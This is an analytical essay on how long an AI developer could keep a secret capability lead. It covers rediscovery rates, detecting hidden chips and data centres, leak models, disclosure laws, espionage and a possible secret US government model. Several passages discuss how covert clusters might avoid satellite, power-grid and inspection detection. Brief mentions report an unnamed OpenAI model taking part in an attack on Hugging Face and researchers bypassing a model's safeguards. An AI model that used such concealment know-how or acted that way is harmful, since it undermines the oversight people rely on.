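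Potter took about 190 history-changing inventions from Wikipedia's timeline for 1800 to 1970 and searched for other people who had worked on each one. He did not count people who had merely wished for such a device or whose approach could never have worked. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable idea or made a serious attempt, and in 72 of these, more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded.

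| Evidence | What counts as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patent interferences | Two applicants claim the same invention and the office issues a decision | 0.02% of patents |
| Bikard's paper twins | Scientists repeatedly cite two papers together | At least 0.04 pairs per 100 papers |
| Hagstrom's survey | Someone else publishes first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein's proteins | Two teams finish closely related structures | 2.9% of proteins |
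| Painter's new words | Two papers introduce a word in the same year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| Later patent rejections | A later application fails for lack of novelty | At most about 8% in a decade |
| Potter's inventions, successes | More than one success or near-success | 38% of major inventions |
| Potter's inventions, all efforts | More than one workable idea or attempt | 55% of major inventions |

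### Why the rates differ so much

Potter's rate for successes is more than a thousand times the rate for patent interferences. Some of the difference comes from the counting methods. An interference required two applicants to claim the same thing at nearly the same time and pursue the dispute to a decision. Potter counted near-successes and allowed long gaps. His list includes the transistor as a multiple because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs applied for its patent. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working transistor with the materials of his time. Potter's 38 per cent is therefore a better guide than his 55 per cent to when a rival would have a working technology.

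Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how important the problem is. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before anyone began work on it. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Structures found by two teams also received more citations over five years, averaging 26 compared with 17. The predicted citations are better evidence than the actual ones, because having two discoverers could itself make a discovery better known. Duplication was also more common for highly cited scientists in Hagstrom's survey and for valuable patents in the patent data.

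Clancy concludes that discoveries people can see will be important probably have many potential discoverers, while most others have few. He is concerned about the exceptions, ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter thinks this may be less of a problem, because his own list includes some such inventions and the overall rate is still high. But he did not calculate a separate rate for them, and he calls his evidence weak. Historians also search harder for forgotten rivals once an invention is famous, which may explain some of his high rate.

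*Assessing Scientific Creativity* (Simonton, 2012) cites Hagstrom's finding that researchers are more likely to be beaten to a result in fields where people agree about what counts as a contribution. Physicists agree on this more than biologists, and biologists more than social scientists. Duplicate discoveries should be more common when everyone in a field wants the same result than when each researcher pursues a different question.

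### When two communities could not read each other

These rates come mainly from people who could read one another's published work. War and politics have occasionally cut whole scientific communities off from one another for years, which is closer to the conditions under secrecy.

The First World War divided scientists into Allied and Central camps. Clancy describes a study of the effects by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. Journals from the other side arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. To see whether the two sides still worked on similar subjects, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated paper titles into English and compared each with the five most similar titles from other countries. Before 1914, American papers had been about as similar to papers from the Central Powers as to other American ones. Their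 similarity to Central papers fell every year during the war and did not fully recover afterwards.

Separated communities therefore drifted towards different problems. This suggests that secrecy can lower h1 in a way the usual rates don't capture, because rivals who see none of the leader's results may stop asking the same questions. But governments on both sides also redirected scientists to war work, and title similarity measures shared subjects rather than shared discoveries.

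The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed fields in Moscow that received much less attention in the United States. When contacts improved in 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. No one he had consulted in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians soon began citing far more Soviet papers.

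Soviet and Western researchers sometimes solved the same important problem without communicating. In 1971 Stephen Cook, working in North America, proved a theorem central to the question of which problems computers can solve efficiently. Leonid Levin published his own proof in the Soviet Union in 1973, and few people in the West knew of it until about 1978, according to Wikipedia's *List of independent discoveries*. So someone else would have discovered Cook's theorem within about two years even if he had never published it.

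Clancy points out that the annual rates from ordinary papers, taken literally, imply that most Soviet results would have been unknown in America. Yet American mathematicians' total output and the number of citations to their papers changed little after the Soviet collapse. Perhaps the most important results had already reached America, or Americans had found them independently. The most direct test would be to check how many of the most cited Soviet results had an American duplicate, but nobody has done this.

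Patent law provides a smaller test of disclosure. In 2000 the United States began publishing most patent applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. Sonja Lück and colleagues found that later applications clashed with pending ones 5 to 15 per cent less often after the change. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work because they could not see the earlier applications. Most clashes continued, however, so secrecy was not their main cause.

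Wartime scientists and Soviet mathematicians lost access to the other side's work, and the other side lost access to theirs. A leading AI company that stops publishing can still read everyone else's papers, and its rivals can still read one another's. This helps the leader, but its rivals remain a large community with common goals, so they are less likely to drift away from the leader's problems than American mathematicians were to drift away from Kolmogorov's.

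### From a rate to a waiting time

If one rival has a probability p of making the discovery in any year, and there are n such rivals, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is

S = (1 − p)^(n × t)

*busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, applies a closely related model to proofs of a theorem. The model assumes researchers work in isolation, which was more realistic before email and cheap international calls.

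Clancy first applies the idea to an ordinary paper, using a combined probability of 2 to 3 per cent a year that someone else makes the same discovery. At that rate, the chance that nobody matches the result within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. If the 2 to 3 per cent instead covers a two-year project, that chance rises to 74 to 82 per cent. For an important discovery, Clancy tries 10 per cent a year, which gives an 81 per cent chance of no match after two years and a 12 per cent chance after 20.

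The 10 per cent is only an illustration, but Potter's count makes it look reasonable for historical inventions. His 38 per cent is a share of inventions, so converting it to an annual rate requires guessing how long other inventors kept working before news of the first success stopped them. If they kept working for five years on average, a rate of about 0.1 per year would produce that many duplicates. If they kept working for only one year, the rate would have to be nearly 0.5 per year, and at that rate an invention would have a 38 per cent chance of staying unmatched for two years.

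The number of rivals can matter as much as the rate at which each one makes discoveries. The next table gives the chance that no rival matches a discovery within two years.

| Rivals able to make it | 10% a year each | 30% a year each | 50% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

If five rival teams each have a 30 per cent chance per year of making the same discovery, the leader has only about a 3 per cent chance of keeping its lead for two years. The teams' combined hazard rate is about 1.8 per year, which is lower than the three or four per year that visible gaps between the leading American companies imply. Five rivals would each need about a 50 per cent chance per year to produce a rate that high.

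The formula assumes that the rivals' chances are independent. In practice, rivals read the same papers, hire from the same universities and can overlook the same ideas. Suppose there are five rivals and two equally likely cases. In the first, each rival has a 30 per cent chance per year of making the discovery. In the second, all five have dismissed the idea, and each has a 3 per cent chance per year. The probability of a two-year lead is then 38 per cent, more than ten times the probability in the first case alone.

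The formula also assumes that a rival can match the leader in a single step. If a capability depends on three discoveries in sequence, and the five rivals share each one as soon as any of them makes it, the leader has a 31 per cent chance of still being unmatched after two years. If the rivals share nothing and each has to make all three discoveries alone, the chance is 83 per cent. These figures assume that no rival has made any of the three when the leader finishes, which is unlikely in a close race, but they show that secrecy among rivals can protect a leader, because if every company stops publishing, each has to repeat more of the others' work.

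### Which case frontier AI resembles

The leading AI developers pursue goals that everyone can see, such as models that write software, prove theorems or carry out research without help. They compare themselves on many of the same benchmarks, and a small improvement can be worth a lot of money. In this they resemble the teams working on the most popular proteins, or Potter's inventors, far more than the average author in PubMed. An annual rediscovery rate of 2 or 3 per cent would be much too low for a capability of this kind.

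The need for compute, however, makes long leads more likely. Edison's competitors could experiment with light bulbs in an ordinary workshop, but only a handful of organisations have enough compute to train a frontier model, so Merton's warning about problems with too few people working on them applies. If only two of the five teams in the example had enough chips, the chance of a two-year lead would rise from 3 to 24 per cent. Compute shortages can also hold back several rivals at once, so their chances of making the discovery are not fully independent. But thousands of researchers without much compute can still discover and publish parts of a method that the large developers then combine.

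Better coding and mathematics are obvious goals, so rivals can pursue them without any hint from the leader, but they may not pursue the particular method that makes a large improvement possible. With o1, rivals were up to 14 months behind. If that were the typical delay, the rate of rediscovery would be about 0.9 per year, and a lead would have an 18 per cent chance of lasting two years. One case is not enough to establish the rate, but this estimate falls between those implied by the visible gaps and by the history of invention.

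A long lead is more plausible if it rests on an idea that rivals have rejected or never thought to try. Such ideas exist in every field, and testing one that looks unpromising is expensive when it requires a large training run. However, rivals can reach the same capability with a different method or more compute, just as Elisha Gray could have supplied telephones without Alexander Graham Bell's patent. Even if nobody leaks or discloses anything, a three-year lead over five capable rivals is as likely as not only if each rival has less than a 5 per cent chance a year of matching the capability by any route.

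## Looking for signs of a hidden project

An undisclosed lead can end when a rival makes the same discovery or when someone notices the project. The detection rate, h2, is the chance per year that someone notices it. Many signs of a project show only that it exists or roughly how large it is, and few show what its models can do, which rivals need to know to realise that they are behind.

The project's location also matters. A government or an obscure company could build a secret data centre. A famous company could develop a secret model in data centres that are already publicly known, so photographs of its buildings would reveal very little.

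### Chips and data centres

Advanced chips are hard to acquire unnoticed because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of these, so a hidden cluster could contain roughly a million chips at most.

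Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres covers sites with only 15 per cent of the chips, because it concentrates on the largest sites. Epoch compiles it from permits, company documents and satellite images. Its analysts estimate how much power a site uses by counting the fans on its cooling units, and they warn that the true cooling capacity may be twice or half what they estimate. Owners often announce the biggest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Hyperion, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in July 2025.

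Analysts recognise a data centre from above mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if its owner tried to hide it, though they think this would be difficult at the upper end.

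Electricity records are another source of evidence, but a state may not need the public grid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and think a government could generate that much covertly.

A cluster of this size could train a large model. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 20,000 H100s running for two years could perform 10^27 operations, roughly 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4's training. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would take about five months. But 100,000 H100s would be only about half a per cent of the world's AI chips, and the project would also need chips for experiments, so it could be years ahead only if its methods were far better than everyone else's.

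### How soon inspectors would find one

The published estimates of how quickly someone would detect a covert project mostly assume that governments have agreed to look for it. Parshall considers an illegal training run in the United States spread over many small sites, each inside a larger business. He assumes that a treaty bans undeclared clusters, that officials can trust the electricity meters, that the project uses grid power and that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit one.

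Electricity records would rule out homes and most small businesses, leaving about 235,000 places that could conceal a cluster of 16 chips. If N is the number of possible sites, m the number that the project uses and n the number that inspectors visit at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

A run of 10^26 operations would need 131 such sites to finish within two years. Inspectors making 2,649 visits a year would see only 2.3 per cent of the possible sites in that time, but would have a 95 per cent chance of finding part of the project.

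| Operations in the training run | Small sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance within two years | Inspections a year in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

In the worst case, the organisers choose much larger businesses as hosts. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and each site needs technicians who might talk. The smallest run in the table would be the hardest to find, but it is only about half the size of GPT-4's, so by itself it would not put anyone ahead.

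The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has made a broader estimate, which assumes that the United States and China jointly supervise chip factories and search sales records for existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the two countries could then locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The forecasters calculate that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. With today's stock, 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, so even this regime could miss a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The forecasters are reassured because they expect such a project to progress slowly, but its speed is much harder to estimate than the number of chips.

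No such treaty exists, so these figures are a better guide to what a determined search could achieve than to the present detection rate. Chip smuggling is a more realistic test. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth only $13.4 million in total. Outsiders therefore know that large-scale smuggling exists, but the top of the estimated range is more than five times the bottom, and even an exact figure would not show what anyone had trained on the chips.

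### When a field goes quiet

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Two years later, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flyorov searched the foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for reactions to their discovery. He found none, and saw that the best-known American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. That year he warned Stalin about a secret American bomb project.

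Flyorov could infer from the silence that a project probably existed, but not how large it was or how close to a bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on AI and national security, that the physicist Leo Szilard had campaigned for this secrecy since 1939. Szilard wanted to keep nuclear results from Germany, and Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. Withholding the papers protected a method but also helped reveal that the research existed.

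The same inference would be harder in AI because the leading American companies have all become secretive. OpenAI published the design, training recipe and data of GPT-3 as recently as 2020, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances by mid-2024. Silence from one of them is therefore normal now. Silence from DeepSeek would be more informative, because it has usually described how it trains its models. If several researchers who work on the same problem suddenly stopped appearing at conferences, that would also be more informative.

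Hiring can also reveal a project and suggest its purpose, especially if the project needs specialists from a small field. But AI researchers change jobs so often that a few departures are weak evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that six would use satellites, while only two would monitor where researchers work. Staff numbers are also a poor guide to a model's capability, since a large team may be working on a product that fails.

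### Leaks

In Grimes's 2016 formula for leaks, if each of N insiders has a chance p per year of exposing a secret, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as a yearly rate, so the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The table applies his lowest and highest values of p to a secret that has lasted five years.

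| Insiders | Exposed within five years, p = 4 in a million | Exposed within five years, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The formula somewhat understates exposure when leaks are likely, because it treats a yearly probability as a rate. With 1,000 insiders and the higher value of p, the corrected chance that at least one talks within five years is 71 per cent. This error matters much less than the uncertainty about p, whose highest value is about 60 times its lowest.

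Grimes's first paper also miscalculated the risk for groups that change in size, because it multiplied the current rate by the whole time since the secret began. Suppose a project has 1,000 insiders for four years and 10,000 in the fifth. At the lower value of p, the original method gives an 18 per cent chance of exposure by the end, as though all 10,000 had been there from the start. Grimes's correction adds up the rate over time and gives 5 per cent. If insiders died or left, the chance given by the original method could even fall from one year to the next, which is impossible for the chance that a secret has already come out.

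AI companies seem to leak more than any of Grimes's historical cases. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios for its November 2026 article about unreleased models. If 20 of them were employees, and Anthropic and OpenAI had 10,000 staff between them, at least 2,000 in a million talked that year, about eight times Grimes's highest rate. At that rate, the chance that 1,000 insiders would all stay silent for a year is 14 per cent.

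But these sources gave rivals little help, because they said that much stronger models existed without saying how they worked. People probably talk less freely about a specific breakthrough. Aschenbrenner points to firms that trade using mathematical models. Their staff could give away the essential methods in an hour's conversation, yet several firms have kept their advantage. The rate of 2,000 in a million is therefore reasonable for rumours that a company has something impressive, but probably too high for a useful account of a particular capability.

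Executives also volunteer information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* quotes Dario Amodei saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude" and cites Sam Altman's goal of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026. Such remarks show what companies are trying to build, but not how well it works.

### The effects of using a model

The best evidence of a model's capability is what it does, but a company can hide much of that evidence by using the model only internally. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all test it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that internal use produces none of this evidence, although it can affect how fast later products improve. Outsiders may therefore see the benefit of a secret research model only months later, and may attribute it to more chips or better staff.

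Using a hidden model to attack other people's systems leaves traces, but the victims may not find them for a long time. Aschenbrenner writes that state hackers find dozens of previously unknown software flaws a year, which take seven years on average to come to light. A government with a model that was unusually good at finding such flaws could use it undetected for much of that time. A victim that discovered an attack might still not know whether a person or a model had found the flaw.

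Parshall cites research showing that a data centre draws power in different patterns when training a model and when running a finished one, which someone with access to the building's meter could distinguish. This could expose a training run that a company had not declared, but not whether the resulting model was any good.

### What companies must tell governments

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that could reveal internal models without anyone having to look for indirect signs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protects some employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and, unlike SB 53, makes developers register with the state. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual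 revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies several ways an internal model could escape attention under these two laws. Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. Neither specifies which changes to a model require a new report before the next quarter. New York's register identifies developers but not their models. Officials in both states receive the company's summary rather than the underlying test results. A company that started using a much stronger model just after filing a summary might therefore say nothing about it for three months, even if it followed the law.

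Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028. The European Union's AI Act also covers AI systems that a company builds for its own use, except those that serve only scientific research. However, it requires detailed reports on a general-purpose model only when the developer puts the model on the market.

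All these laws are about safety, so a company can describe its precautions in detail without saying how far ahead it is. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report the benchmark scores of internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner, and say how these models differ from the ones on sale. Regulators who received such reports from every leading developer could directly compare the developers' most advanced internal models. If the reports stayed confidential, competitors and the public would still not know who was ahead.

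Some outsiders now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

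Even brief access can be useful. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An assessor who stays for months would probably notice if the staff were using a model far better than anything on sale. However, assessors are there to judge safety, and a company has the most reason to redact the details its competitors would most like to know. Assessors make it much harder to hide a model from everyone outside the company, but they may do little to warn rivals.

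### Spies may learn first

A rival state may discover a project long before the public does, as Stalin did through his spies in the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that American AI companies were making this easy. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the companies' most important secrets, that there were almost no background checks, and that a Chinese laboratory could hire one of these people. Google DeepMind admitted that its security was at level 0 on a scale where even level 4 gives only some chance of stopping the most capable states. Aschenbrenner also cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal a model's weights if this were its highest priority, even if the companies did everything they could to stop it.

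He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report based on more than 100 interviews, was similarly pessimistic. It said security had improved somewhat but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks", as quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

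Aschenbrenner's forecast period ended in June 2026, and public evidence does not show whether he was right. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models, which they would have little reason to do if they were receiving American weights as soon as the models were trained. These companies also stayed five to eight months behind for most of 2026. But a shortage of chips could explain that gap even if spies had stolen the methods, and an intelligence service may not share what it steals with companies. Theft can also take time to discover. American authorities announced only in 2024 that they had arrested a man accused of taking AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023.

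Weak security makes a long lead over a capable foreign state less likely. It has less effect on the chance of a long lead over other companies, because a spy has every reason to keep a successful theft secret.

### A project with few chips and few people

The signs described so far are strongest when a project needs many chips and many people. A much better algorithm could reduce the need for chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and that secret American methods could eventually be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. With a tenfold advantage, a project could match a rival's 100,000 chips with 10,000. With a hundredfold advantage, it would need only 1,000, too few for satellites to find reliably.

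This argument is largely circular, because a small project would already have to be years ahead in its methods to match the frontier with so few chips. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a tenfold advantage is about two years of improvement in methods and a hundredfold advantage about four. The project would also have had to find those methods without the large experiments that its rivals can run. A leading company, by contrast, can develop a better algorithm in data centres that everyone knows about, with no visible change in satellite images or electricity bills.

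Automation could also reduce the number of people who know about a project, perhaps from 1,000 to 50 if AI systems did most of the research. If each person had a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking each year, the chance that nobody would talk for five years would rise from practically zero to 61 per cent. However, the company would need to explain why so many researchers had left or changed jobs, and its models could expose the project through their own actions. Outsiders learned of one unnamed OpenAI model because it had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

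A secret method may already be this well protected. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know how a breakthrough works. If 30 people know, the same leak rate per person gives an h2 of about 0.06 per year, or one leak every 17 years on average. For a model that 1,000 employees use, it gives about 2 per year, or one every six months.

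## Judging whether a government could be ahead of the companies

A government can be ahead of the companies without building its own model, because it can get a company's model before anyone else or stop others from using it. Some people outside the AI industry believe that the US government has a classified model more powerful than any company's. There are precedents for such a lead, such as the NSA's head start in cryptography, but a frontier model requires far more money and equipment than a cipher.

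### What a classified American model would need

Going by figures Fortune reported in October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $740 billion between them in 2026, much of it in data centres. The US government publishes only the totals of its two intelligence budgets, which together came to $106.3 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. That money pays for spy satellites, codebreaking and the staff of 18 agencies. If a tenth of it went to a secret model, the project would have about 1.4 per cent of what the four companies planned to invest. The Pentagon has other classified programmes, whose cost is harder to establish.

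The comparison understates the government's position a little, since a secret project would not need chips to serve millions of customers. But even a very large government programme would be small compared with what the companies spend. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.3 per cent of American economic output while it ran. The same share today would be roughly $95 billion a year, less than half of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026.

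The government could afford one large cluster. A site with 100,000 H100s might cost $5 billion, and a military base could probably power it. The government already owns big classified computers. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at a laboratory in California, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. They make up about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI chips.

Time is a bigger obstacle. To be two years ahead in December 2026, the government would have needed today's best capabilities in December 2024. Companies have been increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold a year, while better methods have made that compute roughly three times as effective each year. With the methods of 2024, the government would therefore have needed a training run 4² × 3² = 144 times as large as the companies' largest at the time. If its methods had also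 been two years ahead, it would still have needed one 16 times as large. The growth rates are rough, but no plausible correction would reduce the requirement to a few billion dollars' worth of chips.

The government would also struggle to hire researchers. The main federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay their best people many times that. A contractor could pay more, but many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who usually cannot get a security clearance. The government's one clear advantage is that it has data no company can buy, including intercepted messages, satellite images and unpublished software flaws. This data would help a specialised model much more than a general one.

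### Agencies buy from the companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later ended an agreement with Anthropic, which had refused to let its products be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. OpenAI signed its own contract for AI on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

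Officials with a better model of their own would have had less reason to fight over a supplier's terms. The fight is therefore fairly good evidence against a secret general-purpose model that the military uses widely. It is weaker evidence against one that a single agency keeps for a few tasks, because the officials who sign contracts might not know about that model.

The government's response to Mythos Preview also suggests that it had no similar model. Two months after Anthropic announced the model, a presidential order gave the military and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise their cyber defence. An agency that had been using such a model for a year could already have searched those systems for flaws. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* also reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had approached the frontier faster than intelligence agencies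 expected.

### Thirty days of early access

President Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

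The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, so the government could have it well over a month before the public does. But the government would not be ahead of the developer, and it would be ahead of other companies only while that developer was. The access also comes with limits on use, so an agency allowed to test a model might not be allowed to spy with it.

The government could gain more in knowledge than in capability. If every leading developer took part, the NSA could compare their unreleased models directly and know which company was ahead in cyber capability, while the companies could only guess. Outsiders cannot tell how close the NSA is to being able to do this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it. The Information's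 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government directed the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

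Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law, because it restricted the mere use of a model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including one with open weights, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

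The settlement terms were more useful to the government than the ban. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed to coordinate with officials on future models and to restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and a large amount of compute for testing and research. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Officials cleared a wider launch 12 days later.

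Restricting a model gives the government a lead only if its agencies can keep using it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, so the June order gave the government no known head start. A longer ban on foreign nationals would also have slowed Anthropic's research. Neither restriction was secret, because Anthropic and OpenAI announced them the same day.

An agreement made before a company announces a model could be much harder to notice. The company would keep testing the model, officials would use it, and outsiders would see only a slightly longer gap between products. Axios suggests that companies may also hide their best models from the government for fear of another intervention. That would lower h3, the rate at which developers reveal what they have, and leave officials knowing less than they did before June.

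### How often the US government controlled earlier inventions

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways collected data on 27.5 important technologies from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus, and recorded who controlled their development. Fractions arise where several parties shared the work on a technology. The table uses a slightly adjusted version of his data and counts the US government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and using the technology.

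| Group | Technologies | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost at least $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The higher rates rest on very few cases, so they are an uncertain guide to AI, even though AI is expensive and relations with China are tense. If one of the three expensive government projects belonged in another category, the rate for expensive technologies would fall from 38 to 25 per cent, about the same as the rate for cheap ones.

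The coding is also open to dispute. The aeroplane counts as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, though manufacturers such as Boeing and Lockheed later built huge numbers of aircraft for it. Decoding the human genome also counts as free of government control, although the US government started, directed and mostly funded the Human Genome Project. Counting both as government-controlled would raise the overall rate to 35 per cent. The list includes both a field as broad as nanotechnology and a single technique for altering viruses, but it leaves out the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. A defender of the data could reply that a mixture of stages is reasonable because nobody knows which stage of AI development will be decisive.

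Even a perfect version of the table wouldn't show how likely a secret government lead is, because control doesn't imply secrecy and the data cover technologies whose developers are now known. The 28 per cent is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about who is building AI, but someone who knows that companies train the leading models and sell them to the government should put the chance of a secret government lead far lower. The table is more useful for judging whether the government might take control later, especially in a war.

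### What chip limits mean for a Chinese project

China's government would have less trouble with electricity, since the country generates more than twice as much as the United States, but it would have difficulty getting enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute, which implies a national total of roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret project with 300,000 of them would take 15 per cent of that total from companies that are already short of chips. Those companies would probably release fewer models or charge more for them.

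So far they have done neither on a scale that suggests a hidden competitor for their chips. Lawfare argues that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap. It reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, to about 61 per cent of traffic among the top models in 2026. This is better evidence of low prices than of capability, but it shows that Chinese companies are spending scarce compute on models for the public, many of which they give away.

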